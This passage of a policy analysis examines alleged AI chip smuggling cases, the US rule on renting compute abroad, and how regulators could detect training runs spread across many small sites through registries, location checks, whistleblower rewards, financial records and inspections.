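| New York | March and December 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | 50,000 to 71,000 | One guilty plea; one plea of not guilty; one defendant at large; one newly charged |
| Los Angeles | September 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | 6,000 to 8,500 | Charged |
| Keelung, Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China | 1,040, of which 592 entered China | Nine people charged |

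If all the allegations are true and the three cases don't overlap, they account for roughly 57,000 to 80,000 chips over several years, well below the CNAS median for 2024 alone. The total would be lower if the conspirators in the New York case didn't deliver everything they planned to, and higher if it included uncaught smugglers.

Singapore also charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over $390 million worth of servers that had gone to Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist treat this as further evidence of smuggling to China. At the same prices, the servers would add 8,000 to 11,000 chips.

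### One case as a training run

A B300 peaks at about 2.25e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If a single developer had received all 130 servers in the Taiwanese case and run them for 180 days at 30 percent utilization, they would have delivered:

**130 × 8 × 2.25e15 × 0.30 × 1.56e7 ≈ 1.1e25 FLOP**

That is just over the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP and within the estimated range for Kimi K3. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China could do about 6.2e24 FLOP in the same time, twice as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. They would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold.

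All 130 servers together would need more than 20 years to match Grok 4's training compute. They equal about 2,400 H100s, or 0.3 percent of what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If K3.1 Pro is a fair guide to the compute required, a shipment that hardly changes China's total supply can therefore be enough to train a model with serious hacking ability.

The larger cases come closer to the compute used to train frontier models. If the servers in the Los Angeles case held H100s, they could do 2.8e25 to 3.9e25 FLOP in 180 days, between GPT-4's estimated training compute and about that of Llama 3.1 405B. The same calculation gives 2.3e26 to 3.3e26 FLOP for the New York case, or about half to two-thirds of Grok 4's training compute. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same money.

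Smuggled chips often arrive in batches of a few hundred, and a buyer may not be able to put them all in one building. Methods like DiLoCo and SparseLoCo make it easier to train across separate sites, but they need perhaps 20 to 50 percent more compute with about 20 well-equipped sites. A buyer with smuggled chips in several cities would lose much less this way than by switching to V100s or home computers.

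### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips outside China by sending its data and software over the internet and downloading the finished model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center.

Renting is also affordable. In late November, renting a B300 cost about $7.19 an hour. A run of 1e25 FLOP at 30 percent utilization would take about 4.1 million chip-hours and cost roughly $30 million. Buying enough H100s to do it in 180 days would cost $56 million, but the buyer would keep the chips.

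The US rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster, these customers include any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Hong Kong or Macau, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to bring the limits on remote use closer to those on physical shipments.

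The rule seems to have had some effect already. Data centers in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, though one month's change could have other causes.

Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the interval depends only on computing power, Moonshot would have about half of its computing power abroad.

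Such a delay would matter outside China too, because Moonshot's models are among the strongest that anyone can download. If each release brought the same improvement but took twice as long, the company would fall another six months behind the frontier every year. However, other developers might fill the gap.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, so chip rules aren't responsible for the whole delay.

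Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is right, better methods have made up for part of the lost computing power.

### The controls leak and still bind

Prices in 2024 supported the view that the controls were failing, because a severe shortage should have made chips much more expensive in China. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more there than legal ones did in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. In September 2024, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

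Chinese developers also kept using American hardware. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 whose training chips were known, two used Chinese chips. This is limited evidence of smuggling, because developers could have bought the American chips before the rules tightened. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on H800s it had bought legally.

Moonshot's experience in July 2026 supports both readings. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes allegations that the company used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing Kimi K3. But Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers that same month because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

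A company could find the few thousand chips needed to train K3 and still be short of hardware, because training one model takes far fewer chips than serving millions of users and running experiments for the next model.

Comparing the prices in the court and CNAS cases gives a rough idea of how much smuggling adds to the cost. The Chinese buyer paid about 40 percent more per chip than the American manufacturer charged in the Lui case, though the orders may have been for different equipment. Doing a 1e25 run on Huawei's chips adds a similar amount, about 50 percent, and a company that badly needs one model would pay either premium.

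The amounts look much smaller next to American supply. Suppose smugglers now moved 140,000 chips a year, the CNAS median, and all of them were newer B300s. That would be about 320,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026 but less than 1.5 percent of Nvidia's.

Smuggling on that scale would give Chinese developers enough hardware for several 1e26 FLOP training runs a year, but it wouldn't let them match American companies. The prosecutions therefore weaken the argument that export controls can keep a fixed level of AI capability out of China's reach, but they do much less to weaken the argument that the controls preserve an American lead.

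### Who enforces the controls

BIS had about $55 million for all export enforcement in 2024, around 2 percent of the value of the servers in the New York case. One officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimated that chip smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could spend enforcing the AI chip rules.

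In its 2026 budget request, the White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total funding from $191 million to $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculated that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, still described the agency as badly underfunded in late November.

BIS relies largely on exporters to check their customers, but the law gives companies little reason to look closely. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only if an exporter broke the rules willfully. BIS can fine a company without proving that the company knew about the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

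Checks by companies can also fail. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer. On November 30, shortly before congressional hearings on export controls, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board.

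Prosecutions come too late to stop a training run. In the Los Angeles case, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official in March 2024 that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Federal agents arrested Lui two and a half years later. If the servers held H100s, they could have trained five models in that time, each with about 1e24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The New York case will take longer. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, and a court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

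Prosecutions can still deter others and expose the companies involved, but preventing a delivery requires a review before the chips ship. The November rule adds that review by requiring licenses for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. Prosecutors say the shipments in the Los Angeles case didn't need a license for the destinations on their paperwork. Under the new rule, BIS would have had to approve them first. The rule also gives BIS's small staff more applications to process.

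Congress may add three chip bills to the defense bill. Of these, the Chip Security Act deals most directly with smuggling, through location tracking or inventory checks. A separate bipartisan Senate bill, introduced in April 2025, would reward people who report violations. The AI Overwatch Act would stop legal sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, which could make smuggled ones more valuable. The limits on renting chips abroad come from a Commerce Department rule, so a later administration could withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

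## Whether scattered training would be noticed

To stop a training run, a government has to notice it while it is still underway, because prosecutions come too late. The biggest runs are easy to notice when they take place in one building. A scattered run leaves much weaker physical signs, so regulators would depend more on sales records, money trails and people willing to talk.

### Why a large data center is easy to find

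The largest training runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 homes, according to Kryś and colleagues. Satellites can photograph a site of that size during construction, infrared sensors can detect its heat, and the power company meters its electricity. The owner also has to buy tens of thousands of chips from a few sellers. A company that connects several such sites needs a lot of fiber-optic cable. Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer.

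The physical signs fade quickly as the hardware shrinks. The table uses Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s.

| Hardware in one place | Power | Homes using as much |
|---|---|---|
| 108,000 H100s, enough for 5e26 FLOP in 180 days | 138 MW | 110,000 |
| 2,200 H100s, enough for 1e25 FLOP in 180 days | 2.8 MW | 2,200 |
| 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered | 20 kW | 16 |

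Even a single building hosting a training run at the EU's threshold would look like an ordinary business data center. Power use also reveals little about what the chips are doing, because climate models and financial simulations produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

Spreading the hardware out makes its power use, heat and construction harder to notice, but it increases the number of chips needed because a scattered run wastes some of its computing. It also requires more rooms and more people to look after the chips. Heim and Pilz expected secret builders to need large fiber projects too, but this is a weaker sign now that methods such as SparseLoCo can work over ordinary business connections.

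Watching internet traffic would do little to reveal scattered training. Rahman rates its effectiveness as very low against any opponent, and considers limits on connection speeds an extreme burden on everyone else.

### Four risks, and who creates them

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish distributed training, which has one coordinator, from decentralized training, which may have none. They describe four risks:

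- **Compute structuring.** A customer divides one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a job above a legal threshold. The term comes from banking, where people split up deposits to avoid reporting rules.
- **Spread of capability.** More groups can train advanced models or improve existing ones.
- **Loss of detectability.** Regulators can no longer rely on finding a few huge sites.
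- **Difficulty of shutting down.** A network without an operator may have nobody whom a court could order to stop.

The difficulty of shutting down a training run applies almost only to decentralized training, because a distributed run has an owner. The problem is also still partly hypothetical. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized, and the larger runs since then have also had organizers. Covenant AI ran a program that scored every contribution, and Pluralis ran a central service that admitted each machine.

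Rahman simulated a developer trying to avoid regulation and found that the developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using sites below all proposed registration limits, though the cost rises steeply with scale. The costs are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from results with at most 16 copies of a model to far larger numbers. Rahman also notes that the extra expense makes such a run unattractive unless rules on training become much stricter.

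### What regulators could use

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Reaches chips already sold? | Reaches gaming cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed | If owners declare them | Impractical for cards in homes |
| Location verification | Nvidia's tool in limited use; US bill pending | Newer data center GPUs only | No |
| Whistleblower rewards | Bill for export violations passed the Senate | Yes | Yes |
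| Limits on speed and memory | Proposed | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| Financial investigation | In use against smuggling | Through old sales records | Bulk purchases only |
| Inspections | Some checks on exported chips | Yes | In warehouses, hardly in homes |

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an ID and record where it goes, from the factory until it is scrapped. Owners would have to report each sale or transfer. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, which is feasible while there are so few of them. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nm in 2023.

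The chips already in use are a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its forecasts imply that Nvidia will add at least 22 million in 2026. A registry that started in January 2027 and covered only new chips would miss nearly 38 million H100-equivalents. A run at the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP needs 2,200 H100s, less than 0.01 percent of that total. A registry with small gaps could still show which companies or countries have enough chips to compete at the frontier, but it would need to be almost complete to rule out a single run at the threshold.

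Location verification adds a check on whether a chip is where its owner says. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

**distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2**

A chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server, and its replies to servers in other places narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

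On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require newer companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds," to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool estimates GPUs' locations from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Even if all 100,000 were B300s, they would equal only about 1.4 percent of the computing power Epoch counted at the end of 2025.

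Location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the think tank CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to show that a server licensed for Malaysia has moved to China, but not to reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't reveal a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia. A well-funded opponent might also be able to fake a location.

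Nvidia says the signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and H200. Ansari cites research suggesting that the H100's security hardware could support location checks, so software might close part of this gap. But Rahman says that chips without suitable firmware can't be upgraded, so they would stay outside the system for as long as they are in use.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill, Faisal reports, but it wasn't yet law. The chip industry's trade association had called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker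 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A March committee version of the bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies to chips exported or transferred abroad and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that scope, the law will help against smuggling but will not help detect a training run scattered across the United States.

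### Tips, money and inspections

Rewards for whistleblowers need no new hardware, so they work for chips of any age. They would be modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for export violations, and Rahman reported in May that the Senate had passed it. The act wouldn't cover unauthorized training on legally bought chips, for which Rahman proposes a parallel program. That program would also require a law that makes some training illegal or at least reportable.

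Scattered projects are especially exposed to tips, because someone has to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each worker independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing the project, a team of ten would have about a 10 percent chance of exposure, and a team of 200 would have an 87 percent chance. The second figure is probably too high, because real workers influence one another and many wouldn't know what the machines were for. Still, a larger team is clearly more likely to be exposed, which is a disadvantage for anyone who tries to replace one large site with many small ones that need more workers.

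Financial investigators look for purchases that don't fit a company's stated business, or for smaller purchases that together should have been reported. They need access to bank and sales records and enough staff to follow them. Rahman thinks private companies in market economies could hardly hide spending on this scale. That may be too confident, since prosecutors believe one smuggling scheme worth about $2.5 billion began more than two years before the first charges. Customs data can also show unusual flows of chips through third countries. None of these records would reveal much about volunteers, who bought their gaming cards one at a time for other reasons.

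Cloud companies have better records because they bill customers for chip time. Ansari describes a proposal, limited to rented chips, in which each company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at their code or data. The companies would have to combine their totals to catch compute structuring, in which a customer splits training among several companies to stay under the threshold.

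Software can also check power use, network traffic and chip activity for signs of training. In tests on data from a cooperative computing center, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if illegal training were rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 sites, ten of which are training illegally, and the software correctly classifies 95 percent of both the illegal and the innocent sites. It would flag nine or ten illegal sites and about 500 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. Nobody has systematically tested how the software performs when someone is trying to fool it.

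Inspectors can settle such doubts by visiting, but they need a legal right of entry, technical training and a reason to choose one building over another. Rahman points to the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. If inspectors chose 18 sites at random from 1,000 that included five illegal ones, they would have about a 9 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. Inspections therefore work best after a tip, an odd purchase or a missing chip has narrowed the search, and finding one illegal site can then expose the others.

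Visits also have to come at short notice. The March version of the Chip Security Act allowed "periodic" audits as one way to comply. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move equipment before a scheduled visit. The wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, so whether owners got warning would depend on how the Commerce Department applied it.

### Why memory should count

Most rules define a large group of chips by its speed. President Biden's revoked order, for example, required owners to report groups that exceeded 1e20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but only if fast links connected the chips. That definition misses almost all scattered hardware.

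Rahman recommends requiring registration for any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Memory limits how large a model each site can hold. If a model doesn't fit, the developer has to train a smaller one or split it across the internet, and both waste computing power. Rahman estimates that adding the memory limit would raise the cost of an unregistered run at the EU's threshold by about half. A developer would also need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, which would mean more staff and more chances for someone to report it.

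The limit would cover old chips as well as new ones, since it depends on what someone owns rather than when they bought it. Enforcing it would still require a registry, tips or inspections.

Rahman would count only high-bandwidth memory toward the memory limit, and gaming cards don't have any. A rendering company could own hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory without reaching that limit. It would still reach the speed limit with about 75 RTX 5090s in one place.

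### Privacy and ordinary computing

All these measures collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. A registry shows who owns valuable hardware, and location checks show where they keep it. Combined cloud records could reveal which companies are starting large projects, which competitors would pay to know. Governments could use the same information against journalists, dissidents or foreign firms. Some proposals would also let a regulator slow or disable a chip whose license had expired. Ansari considers the main objection political, since few countries would want another government to hold that power over their computers.

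Supporters of registration reply that it could exempt nearly everyone. A research workstation with four to eight GPUs is well below Rahman's limit, and so is a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Rahman rates the burden of a registry as low and that of whistleblower rewards as very low.

This reply is convincing for a limit of 16 H100s but less so for the limits that might follow. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year to give the same protection, and that single eight-chip server would need registering. A law could slow this expansion by requiring a new vote before each reduction. It could also let regulators see only totals unless a court approved a closer look. Either safeguard would leave some small projects unseen, and a legislature would have to decide whether the added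 privacy justified that risk.

### Volunteers, companies and states

Volunteer projects are the easiest to notice because they have to advertise. Covenant AI, Pluralis and CrowdGPT all invited contributors in public, and a regulator could have joined. Acting against such a project would be harder. Each volunteer may own only one gaming card, far below any proposed limit, so a law would have to treat the network as a single project, as the draft treaty does. The regulator could then act against the organizers, but if a network had no organizers, the regulator would have to pursue thousands of individual owners in many countries.

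A company that wants to train in secret has more to hide, including employees, invoices, leases and possibly cloud accounts. Rahman rates both whistleblower rewards and a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the measures reinforce one another best against companies. A company also has property and executives, so a government that finds the run can usually stop it.

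A state can train in one large building without hiding it from its own authorities. It controls the inspectors, banks and police, and it can punish anyone who talks. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower rewards against states as low, and that of a registry with location checks as medium. Chinese-made chips would not carry American tracking, and foreign inspectors could enter only if China agreed. Satellites and spies would still find the largest sites, as they do for other military and industrial projects. Other governments would have much less evidence of a 1e25 FLOP run, which might need only a few megawatts.

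A treaty could give inspectors access, but Ansari finds that the tools treaties most need, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips, are the furthest from ready. Ansari considers it more realistic to require equipment that shows when someone has interfered with it, like the equipment nuclear inspectors use.

### A trial of detection

A government could test this with a harmless training run. One team would train a small model for 60 days on 20 rented servers in different places, with the owners' consent. Another team would try to find those servers among several hundred sites doing other heavy computing, such as animation or weather modeling. Renting the servers would cost about $1.4 million at $50 an hour each, which is what the servers in Covenant AI's network would have cost.

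The searchers should first receive power and heat readings, then registry and location data, then purchase records, and finally tips from some of the people who installed the machines. This would show how much each source adds and whether the more intrusive ones are worth having. A separate, supervised round should let the training team try to avoid detection. The government could publish the success rates but not the tactics.

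The organizers should track false alarms as carefully as successes. If the searchers checked 300 innocent sites and wrongly flagged none, the false alarm rate would probably be below 1 percent, by the statistical rule of three. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 innocent sites, again with none wrongly flagged. The organizers should also record how many uninvolved people's records the searchers opened, and on which day they found enough of the network to stop the run.
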